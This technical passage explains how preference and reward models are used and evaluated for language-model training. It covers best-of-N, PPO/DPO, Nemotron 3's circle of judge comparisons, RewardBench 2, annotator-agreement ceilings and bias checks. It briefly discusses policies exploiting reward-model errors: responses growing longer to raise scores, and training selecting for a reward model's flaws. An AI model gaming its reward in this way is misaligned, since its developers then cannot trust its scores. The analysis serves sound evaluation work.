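A preference model that estimates its own uncertainty offers another safeguard. Wang and colleagues measured the doubt about each winner by how often the second-placed response's sampled scores exceeded the winner's. When they set aside the 30% of questions with the most doubtful winners, accuracy on the rest rose by 2.8 points on average, and on mathematics from 50.8% to 57.0%. This is useful where a system can pass doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. When the model had to answer every question, penalising responses with widely spread scores raised average accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

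### Labelling the policy's own responses

Best-of-16 generates 16 answers for every request, for as long as the system runs. Training the policy moves most of the computation to before release. Cui and colleagues also used UltraRM as the reward for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with 80 rounds of 512 samples. That makes about 41,000 responses, which is how many extra answers best-of-16 generates across about 2,700 requests. Each response takes more compute in training, because the policy's weights also have to be updated.

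PPO raised UltraLM's win rate on AlpacaEval from 80.7% to 86.3%, a smaller gain than best-of-16 gave. UltraLM started higher here than in the best-of-N test, which used more random sampling. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, its win rate rose from 39.9% to 57.8% on one set of prompts and from 38.2% to 64.9% on another. Its average on 11 tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. Training against UltraRM greatly improved the policy's win rates, which GPT-4 judged, but added little to its abilities.

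A developer can also train on the rankings without reinforcement learning. The simplest method, rejection sampling, trains the policy to imitate the top-ranked response to each prompt. Meta used it for Llama 2 and Llama 3. DPO also uses low-ranked responses. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the preference model's ranking determines which are labeled chosen and which rejected. The trained policy can then write responses for another round.

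Raychev and colleagues trained their story-writing policies this way. The preference model evaluates the responses, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, and all the training pairs come from the policy itself.

PairRM was an early model that anyone could download for this job. LLM-Blender supplies one function that ranks a list of responses and another that compares two, and suggests connecting the second to standard training software. With five responses per prompt, comparing all pairs in both orders takes 20 model runs, so 20,000 prompts need 400,000. That is manageable for a model as small as PairRM, and the developer only has to do it once per round. PairRM's limit on response length is a bigger constraint, so a scalar model is the safer choice for a policy that writes long answers.

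Using the preference model to label training pairs also selects for its errors. In the example with one flawed response in 1,000, ranking five samples for each of 20,000 prompts would produce about 100 pairs in which the flawed response is the chosen one. All of these pairs train the policy toward the same flaw. If the policy then produces the flaw more often, the next round will contain more such pairs. Developers who repeat this process should therefore read some of the chosen responses between rounds.

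### Nemotron 3's circle of comparisons

The compute needed to compare pairs matters most in reinforcement learning, where the comparisons are repeated at every step. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a way to use a large reasoning judge with little compute. The policy has 31.6 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The judge, built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, is more than seven times as large.

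The judge reads a conversation and two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also compares them on a scale from 1, where the first response is far better, to 6, where the second is far better. NVIDIA trained it with GRPO on preference data that included HelpSteer3 and human votes from a public chatbot arena. The reward was the negative sum of the judge's errors on the three numbers, minus a further 10 if it broke the output format. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge gives 4, 3 and 3, the reward is −2. This reward gives partial credit for being close, unlike one that depends only on whether the verdict is correct.

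When training the policy, NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each prompt, arranged them in a circle, and had the judge compare each only with the next: the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, with the sixteenth compared with the first. This took 16 calls to the judge, whereas comparing all pairs would have taken 120. With 128 prompts per training step, the total fell from 15,360 calls to 2,048. Each response appeared in two comparisons, once in each position, which reduced the effect of position bias. Its basic reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

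The circle depends on those helpfulness scores. A score from 1 to 5 means roughly the same thing everywhere in the circle, so responses that are never compared directly can still be ranked against each other. If the judge only named a winner, each response would have zero, one or two wins, depending heavily on its neighbours. Even with a perfect judge and a random order, the eighth-best of 16 responses would win both of its comparisons 27% of the time and lose both 20% of the time.

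The program uses the comparison rating only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. It subtracts the rating from 3.5, then adds the result to the first response's score and subtracts it from the second's. If both responses score 4 and the rating is 3, a slight preference for the first, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5. If the rating is 2, they become 5.5 and 2.5. Two responses that the judge scored as equally helpful can therefore end up further apart than two that it scored 4 and 3.

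### Keeping the responses short

With this reward alone, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the added length was in the policy's reasoning before its answer. The judge's input did not include this reasoning, so NVIDIA does not regard the growth as reward hacking. Longer reasoning tends to improve the score, so the policy learned to reason for longer even on everyday prompts that don't need it.

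NVIDIA therefore adjusted each reward according to how long the response was compared with the other 15. For the reasoning part, the program first computes

w = 1 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

so the shortest has w = 1 and the longest has w = 0. It subtracts the group's average w, multiplies the result by 0.5, and adds it to the reward. It does the same for the answer part. For a group of four, to keep the example small, the adjustments for reasoning would be:

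| Tokens of reasoning | w | Adjustment to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | +0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | +0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | −0.28 |

The adjustments add up to zero, so a difficult prompt that needs long answers doesn't lower the rewards of the whole group. But the adjustments for the longest and shortest reasoning always differ by half a point, even when the lengths are 1,000 and 1,010 tokens.

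A penalty like this could teach the policy to write short, bad answers. To counter that, the response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get a bonus of 0.5, but only if that response's basic reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

### Comparing every response with a pivot

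*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) describes another way to avoid comparing all pairs. The program picks one of the policy's responses at random as a pivot and compares it with each of the others in both orders.

| Scheme, for 16 responses | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|
| All pairs, both orders | 240 |
| Random pivot, both orders | 30 |
| Circle, one order per pair | 16 |

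The pivot scheme takes nearly twice as much computation as the circle, but it compares every response with the same opponent. If a poor pivot leads the judge to score the other responses too highly, they all benefit about equally, and GRPO's normalisation removes most of the effect. In a circle, a weak response could inflate its two neighbours' scores without affecting the rest. The pivot scheme still fails when the pivot is so poor that every other response gets the top score.

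The paper's main experiments in mathematics used neither scheme, because the judge scored each response on its own. They are more relevant to how to train a judge. Aggarwal and colleagues had the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 responses to each of a set of difficult problems. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, marked each response as correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained a judge built from Qwen3-32B to predict the marks, using 18,774 of these examples.

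Policies trained with this judge did better in mathematics and in following instructions than policies trained with Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter scalar model. But the judge was four times as large and had been trained on this policy's own responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. Comparisons with other judges are more informative. The judge trained on the policy's responses led to better policies than either gpt-oss-120b judging directly or judges trained on other models' responses. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that the judge has to be considerably stronger than the policy.

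### How RewardBench 2 tests preference models

Most developers choose an existing preference model by its benchmark scores instead of training their own. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unpublished, real conversations between users and chatbots. Using unpublished prompts matters because older benchmarks reused prompts from well-known tests, and a reward model could have been trained on those.

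Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, and the preference model has to rank the right one first. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a benchmark of pairs. A model that picks the right response from a pair 90% of the time will rank it above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time, if its errors are independent.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong |
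|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | wrong responses contain factual errors, often small ones |
| Precise instructions | 160 | only the right one obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | only the right one reaches the correct answer |
| Safety | 450 | the right one refuses or complies as written guidelines require |
| Focus | 495 | wrong responses answer a slightly different question |
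| Ties | 102 | several responses are equally correct |

Malik and colleagues built each domain differently. For factuality, GPT-4o labelled responses as accurate or inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. The team dropped the roughly 30% of cases where the two models disagreed. For precise instructions, a program checks whether each response follows the rule, and all four responses come from the same model so that differences in general quality don't reveal the correct one.

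The ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it does better if the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, scoring "red" well above "green" would train the policy to always answer "red."

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so one ties question counts for almost five times as much as one focus question. Overall scores can therefore hide large differences, as these results from 2025 show:

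| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Overall | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Gemini scored 12 points higher than Skywork's scalar model on mathematics, although Gemini's overall score was lower. For picking the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem, the mathematics row is more relevant than the overall score. The general-purpose judges in the table are now old, and replacing them with their successors may well change the order.

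### Benchmark scores and best-of-N

A benchmark score is only useful if it predicts how well the preference model will perform in use. Malik and colleagues tested whether scores predict best-of-N performance, using 113 reward models. The imitation-trained Tulu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Each reward model picked one response per prompt, and the team scored the picks.

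The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and the mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and programming well. The focus and ties domains were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

The correlation is that high partly because the 113 models differed widely, so it doesn't mean that a lead of a few points is reliable. Among the models whose full results Malik and colleagues list, one that scored 60.0 on the benchmark picked better responses than one that scored 68.7 (an average of 53.6 against 52.4).

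The choice of preference model may hardly matter when the policy is strong and the prompts are easy. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, too many of the 16 responses were already correct for a good reward model to make much difference.

### Benchmark scores and training

The same benchmark was a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results. The table groups the results from Malik and colleagues' experiment, which used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

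| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the Tulu 3 series, trained on Tulu 3 pairs, some with Skywork pairs added | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately or unusually poor ones from the same series | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the same series, trained on Skywork pairs only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

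The benchmark identifies reward models that are too poor to use, but it isn't informative above that level. In the first row, the benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but the trained policies differ by only 1.2. Without the three poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy result across the other 14 is about −0.7, because the highest-scoring reward models came from a different series.

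The models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made the best picks in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 or more in the first row. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both start from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in the training that followed. The difference in gains persisted when the team changed the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and it also appeared with other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations.

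The cause isn't known. In best-of-16, the reward model only scores responses that the starting policy already writes. PPO changes the policy, and a reward model from another series may give inaccurate scores to the responses that appear during training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, which could push the policy towards a style that doesn't suit it. The second-to-last row suggests that the prompts also matter, since those reward models had not been trained on the kind of prompts that PPO used.

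The finding comes from one policy, and all the reward models shared its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the finding some support. They trained the same Tulu 3 policy with three reward models and measured the results on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by an automatic judge. The policy scored 59.4 before this training.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Policy on MT-Bench |
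|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| DRM-Multi (their own) | 65.6 | 74.8 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 73.6 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest of the three policies. Because there were only three models and the differences were small, this could be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning takes more resources than DPO and may not produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained reward models only on Tulu 3's pairs. Excluding the poor reward models, PPO brought the policy to between 59.5 and 60.7, while DPO on the same pairs reached 60.3 without a reward model.

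## Measuring agreement with human judgements

A preference model can do well on benchmarks and still rank responses differently from the people who will read them. A developer can check by asking people to choose the better response in each of many pairs and counting how often the model ranks the same response higher. To interpret the result, the developer also needs to know how often people agree with each other, because no model can match both people when they choose differently.

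InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI hired these 40 contractors based on a screening test, and a more varied group might agree less often. Ouyang and colleagues say the model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly these labellers and the researchers. In a preliminary experiment, however, labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

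### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose that in every pair most people prefer one response, and that each annotator picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single annotator on about 84% of them. A model that found the majority's choice in 90% of pairs would match a single annotator on 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 77%, of pairs. Counting the other 23% as errors would give an error rate more than double the model's real one, which is 10%.

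Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and annotators are evenly split on the other 54%. Annotators again agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but a perfect predictor scores only 73%. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling lies between this case and the one where all pairs are equally hard.

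The table shows the ceiling when the label is the majority vote of several annotators.

| Votes per pair | All pairs equally hard | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 93% | 73% |
| 5 | 97% | 73% |

More votes cancel individual slips, but they can't produce a majority view where people are evenly split.

People don't always agree with their own earlier judgements either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could be off by about 11 points, but the researchers still thought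 the slight preferences too unreliable to use and tested models only on the strong ones.

### How to run the check

The test pairs should resemble the ones the model will rank. If it will choose among 16 responses from one policy, each test pair should be two randomly drawn responses from that policy to a prompt that a real user wrote. It's best to use one pair per prompt, since a model tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together. Annotators should see the responses in random order, without knowing which one the preference model picked.

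Collecting several votes per pair mainly helps measure how much people agree. Spreading the same number of votes over more pairs gives a slightly better estimate of accuracy. The model above picks the majority's choice 90% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard and the agreement rate is known, a developer with 600 votes could estimate that 90% to within about 5.0 points from 600 pairs with one vote each, or 5.8 points from 200 pairs with three each. A reasonable compromise is to collect one vote on most pairs and three to five on a random subset.

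The developer also has to decide what to do with ties. Suppose annotators call 25 of 100 pairs a tie, and the model, which always picks a winner, matches them on 54 of the other 75.

| Treatment of ties | Model's score | Score from flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Give half credit | 66.5% | 50.0% |
| Count every tie as a miss | 54.0% | 37.5% |

The same model and votes give scores 18 points apart depending on how ties are treated, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both treat ties the same way. Dropping ties is reasonable for a developer who wants to pick the best response, because either choice would have been fine. The share of ties is still worth reporting, since a high share means the choice often doesn't matter.

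For n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 72% on 1,000 pairs has a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, uses a wider bound that holds for any accuracy and any number of pairs. It gives a margin of 4.3 points in this example. Under this bound, 185 pairs are enough for a margin of 10 points, 738 for 5 points and 4,612 for 2 points. Neither calculation accounts for careless annotators, test pairs that differ from real use, or a developer who tries 30 models on the same pairs and reports the best.

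Comparing two preference models takes fewer votes than these numbers suggest. Suppose that on 500 pairs both models are right 300 times, only model A is right 65 times, only B is right 40 times, and both are wrong 95 times. A scores 73% and B scores 68%. Treating the two scores as separate measurements gives the difference a margin of 5.6 points, so A's lead could be chance. But the 395 pairs on which the models agree add the same number of correct answers to both scores. Accounting for this reduces the margin to 4.0 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could also have skipped the votes on those 395 pairs, since the models' choices show where they agree.

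In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) test reward models only on the pairs where their scores differ most. Comparing ten reward models, with ten pairs for each match-up, took only 450 judgements. The resulting ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the leading scalar model on that benchmark, came last, agreeing with the referee on 24.9% of its pairs.

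That figure doesn't estimate how often the model is right on ordinary pairs, because the method deliberately picks extreme ones. It may also favour models with widely spread scores, since a pair can qualify when one model scores the two responses very differently and the other scores them almost the same. The referee was Claude Sonnet 4, so the study doesn't directly measure agreement with people, though the selection method would work just as well with human referees.

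### UltraFeedback's annotators and GPT-4

Cui and colleagues checked the judge behind UltraFeedback in this way. They took 100 pairs from UltraFeedback and 100 from each of three test sets, and had three students label every pair as a win, a tie or a loss. Random guessing among the three labels would give 33% agreement.

| Judge | Average agreement with single annotators | Agreement with the majority of the other three judges |
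|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| Annotator 1 | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| Annotator 2 | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| Annotator 3 | 55.1% | 62.0% |

GPT-4 agreed with a student slightly more often than two students agreed with each other, although with 400 pairs each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Its lead is clearer in the last column, where each student is compared with the majority vote of the other two students and GPT-4. Voting cancels some of the students' individual errors, so a judge that usually shares the common view should agree with a majority more often than with any one person.

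Some of the rise from 59.7% to 68.6% may instead come from dropping pairs with no majority, which occur when three people each choose a different one of the three answers. Cui and colleagues dropped such pairs in a related comparison, and if they also did so here, they removed some of the hardest cases.

The students agreed with each other less than InstructGPT's labellers did, even after allowing for the students' third answer option. The labellers' 73% agreement with two options is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while the students' average of 56.1% with three options is only 34% of the way. GPT-4 was about as good as one more student annotator, but given how often the students disagreed, that is not a very demanding standard.

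### PairRM's scores in 2023

PairRM, the small comparator described earlier, came out with these agreement figures, which LLM-Blender lists beside GPT-4's:

| Test | Random choice | PairRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J pairs, eight kinds of task | – | 59.05 | 61.9 |
| MT-Bench, human judgements | 34.26 | 59 | 63.87 |
| HHH-Alignment (helpful, honest, harmless) | 50 | 84.62 | 88.69 |

On MT-Bench, PairRM's improvement over random choice in agreeing with human judgements was 84% as large as GPT-4's. The gap between the two models depended on the task. GPT-4 scored 69.2 to PairRM's 58.3 on the Auto-J test's code pairs, but PairRM was slightly ahead on exam questions. PairRM scores about 59 on one test and 85 on another, mostly because the tests differ in how many answers they allow and how obvious the better response is.

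These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a small trained comparator could come close to GPT-4, which was the best general-purpose judge at the time, but other models have long since surpassed it.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 16,038 pairs judged by 6,120 people, with prompts in more than 121 languages and responses from 20 models. Accuracy excludes ties, so guessing scores 50%. The voters wrote the prompts themselves and wanted an answer, so their votes are closer to ordinary use than paid annotation is.

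A group of language-model judges scored highest, at 68.6%. GPT-4o alone reached 67.7%, and the best scalar model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored lowest, at 56.6%, which is below the 59.8% achieved by always choosing the longer response. Later models have not scored much higher, including J1's larger judge (66.3%) and the scalar model that beat it (68.3%).

The ceiling for this test is unknown, because each Arena pair has one vote from one user and the votes alone can't show how often two users would agree. The ceiling of 73% to 84% comes from a small team of trained labellers, so comparing these scores with it doesn't show that the best models are nearly as good as they can be.

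Frick and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict how users judge models trained with the reward models. They had nine reward models each rank 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on each set of rankings, and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days without knowing which model they were judging. The original model, without DPO training, scored 1178, and each score has a margin of about 10 points.

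| Reward model | Accuracy on single pairs | Correlation with users' ranking of 20 models | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
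| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that did no better than the untrained one. The best policy led the untrained one by 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that users would prefer it about 55% of the time.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure, and its best version reached a correlation of 0.80. Results on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with these policies' scores. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the Arena scores better than its average performance did, perhaps because training exploits the kinds of responses that the reward model scores inaccurately.

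With nine models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the figure is probably too high because the researchers picked the best of many measures. The test pairs and the final votes also came from the same website, so a reward model that had learned the tastes of Arena users would do well on both. The result is still stronger evidence than most benchmarks offer, because people judged the trained policies. The RewardBench 2 experiment, in which the benchmark predicted training results poorly, used automatic tests to evaluate the policies.

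### Ranking single responses and ranking whole models

The second and third columns of the table measure different abilities. To rank 20 models, a judge compares many of their responses and adds up the wins, so random errors largely cancel. Suppose people prefer model A's responses to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge has a 65% chance of matching each vote, whichever model won. The judge picks A in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 53%, of comparisons. A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 6, but over 2,000 comparisons the judge will almost certainly put A first. It still gets 35% of individual votes wrong, and these errors can't cancel when someone uses the judge to choose between just two responses.

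A judge can rank models correctly without learning to tell better responses from worse ones. Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's in 60% of votes. A judge that recognised model A's style and always chose A's response would match 60% of the votes and rank the two models correctly, but it could only guess which of two responses from model A people would prefer.

Skywork-Gemma-27B has the lowest accuracy in the table but the highest correlation with users' ranking of models. The policy trained on its rankings was no better than the untrained one. Across the nine reward models, this correlation had almost no relation to the Arena scores. A developer who wants to rank candidates should therefore ignore claims that a judge reproduces a leaderboard, however high the correlation.

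Preference Proxy Evaluations includes a separate test that compares responses from the same model. Each prompt has 32 responses from one of four models, so a preference model can't improve its score by recognizing which model is stronger. A program marks each response as correct or incorrect. Athene-RM-70B preferred the correct response in 69% of pairs, on average over five subjects, while choosing the longer response worked only 46% of the time. Because the labels measure correctness, they can't replace human votes on matters of taste.

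Candidates from one policy are also often close in quality, which makes them harder to rank. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected human ratings of answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models and language-model judges matched the ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality, and also when annotators disagreed. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because any correlation falls when the items compared hardly differ. Even so, average accuracy on a broad benchmark overstates how well a preference model will rank 16 good answers to one question.

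### A public and a proprietary reward model

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models on human votes, excluding ties. One was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. The other was a private scalar model from LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena. It has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The margins below follow from the number of pairs.

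| Prompts | Pairs | Private model | Public model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6.2 | 57.3% ± 6.9 | 16.6 ± 9.3 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 70.8% ± 8.1 | 16.7 ± 10.1 |
| Other expert topics | 200 | 71.5% ± 6.3 | 65.5% ± 6.6 | 6.0 ± 9.1 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% ± 4.4 | 59.6% ± 5.0 | 14.6 ± 6.6 |

On coding, the public model was barely distinguishable from random guessing. The margins of error on the differences between the two models' scores treat those scores as independent, although both models judged the same pairs. In the worst case, where the models' mistakes overlap as little as possible, the margin on coding would be 11.4 points, so the private model's lead there is real. Its lead on other expert topics could be due to chance.

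The private model scores 87.5% on mathematics, above the 84% ceiling calculated from InstructGPT's labellers. This is possible because people agree more when one answer is clearly right. A ceiling applies to a test only if both use the same kind of prompts and annotators.

The result suggests that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to choosing a preference model, since a model closely related to the public one scores highest among scalar models on RewardBench 2. It doesn't show that private models are better in general. LM Arena's model is four times as large, was trained on a huge number of human preferences, and comes from the organisation that runs the website where the test votes were cast. Much of its lead may come from having learned what those voters like, which would help a developer whose users resemble them but might not help one building a tool for lawyers.

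Li and colleagues also used both reward models to rank 18 language models on coding, mathematics and expert topics. The private model's rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the public leaderboards for these topics, compared with 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25 for the public model's. The public model's errors did not average out, even though each topic had at least 200 prompts and every language model answered all of them. Adding prompts can't correct a ranking if the reward model consistently favours the way some language models write.

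Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In another part of Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4's judgements gave their trained model an average win rate of 67.3% over three sets of prompts, close to the 64.3% from the students' judgements. But GPT-4's figure was 11 points below the students' on Evol-Instruct prompts and almost 15 points above it on UltraChat prompts.

### Tests where tastes differ

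Most test sets are built on the assumption that one response is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark where the best response depends on what the user asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in style, such as how formal, technical or brief they are, and a separate prompt written to suit each one. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short formal response suits a user who asks for a precise legal definition, while a long casual one suits a user who asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

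Of 24 model configurations, Qwen3-235B was the best at picking the intended response out of four, with an accuracy of 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li prompted this large language model to rank all four responses at once. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from the comparison above scored 49.16% and had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%.

The Skywork model and Qwen3-235B differed much more in how stable their rankings were. Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice without changing the request. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time. A developer who prompts a language model to rank candidates should try several wordings before trusting the order.

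These low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do on the same task. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, other language models filtered them, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. If people shown the same four responses would choose the intended one 70% of the time, a score of 49% would be much less of a failure than it seems. Each prompt also includes the preference, so the benchmark tests whether a model follows a request about style, not whether it handles real disagreement between two people who ask the same thing.

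*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the particular user wanted to learn. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers those points (the chosen answer) and another that avoids them (the rejected answer). Human annotators scored the chosen answers above 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones below 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4.2 on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

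The highest accuracy on any of the three topics was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash itself, with a margin of about 3 points. But in the main test the models were given only the question and the answers, and nothing about the user, so they could beat chance only where the user wanted what most users want or the rejected answer was worse for everyone. Annotators rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on general quality, which suggests that some were worse for everyone. The main result is therefore weak evidence about whether reward models can adapt to a person.

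In a follow-up experiment, Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the reward models' input, and accuracy fell. They then trained another model to turn those questions into a short list of what the user probably wanted. When the reward models were given this list, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. Reward models seem able to use a description of what someone wants but bad at working it out from raw history, which their training never included.

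### Is disagreement noise?

The ceiling calculation treats disagreement as error around a single majority view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this approach assumes that each person has a preference, the annotation task captures it, and combining the votes recovers the truth when people disagree. The paper accepts that these assumptions sometimes hold. Some votes express a stable preference, others express a weak one that depends on the context, and others are cast without any preference because the annotator had to choose an answer.

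If disagreement between annotators is mostly noise, the remedy is a better statistical method, such as Dawid and Skene's from 1979, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives the reliable ones more weight. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that such methods can produce good labels even from non-experts and do better than a simple majority vote. But if annotators disagree because they want different things, the same method will treat a consistent minority as unreliable and reduce its influence. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and questions what a majority label measures when several responses are acceptable.

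A developer can test whether annotators disagree because of random error or stable differences in taste by having the same people judge some pairs twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers. If all disagreement were random error around a shared view, people would agree with their own earlier votes no more often than with other people's. Suppose two annotators agree with each other 65% of the time, but each agrees with their own earlier votes 85% of the time. Much of their disagreement must then come from stable differences. If both figures were 65%, there would be no evidence that their tastes differ.

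The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that noise can be large, at least for slight preferences about how an assistant uses its memory. That figure isn't comparable to InstructGPT's 73%, because the tasks and the people were different. Published studies usually report how often annotators agree with each other but not how often they agree with themselves, so the proportion of disagreement that comes from noise rather than real differences is mostly unmeasured. This proportion surely varies with the prompt, because people can settle a disagreement about whether a program runs by running it, but may both be right when they disagree about a poem.

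Whatever causes people to disagree, a developer can use the preference model to predict what share of them will prefer each response, not just which response most will prefer. *Judging with Confidence* trains judges to do this, and a Bradley–Terry model already outputs a probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. A model that predicts 60% and a model that predicts 95% both pick A, so they have the same accuracy, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote (1 for A, 0 for B), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.36. When the predicted split is close, a system can show the user both responses, which is often the best option if no ranking can settle the disagreement.

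## Finding and reducing biases

A bias pushes a preference model's verdicts in the same direction, so unlike random error, it doesn't cancel out over many comparisons. Developers can find a bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and checking whether it does.

### Position

A comparator or pairwise judge reads one response after the other, and its design doesn't guarantee that it treats both positions equally. The swap test checks for position bias by running every pair in both orders. A judge that responds only to content picks the same response both times, while one that follows position might always pick whichever response comes second.

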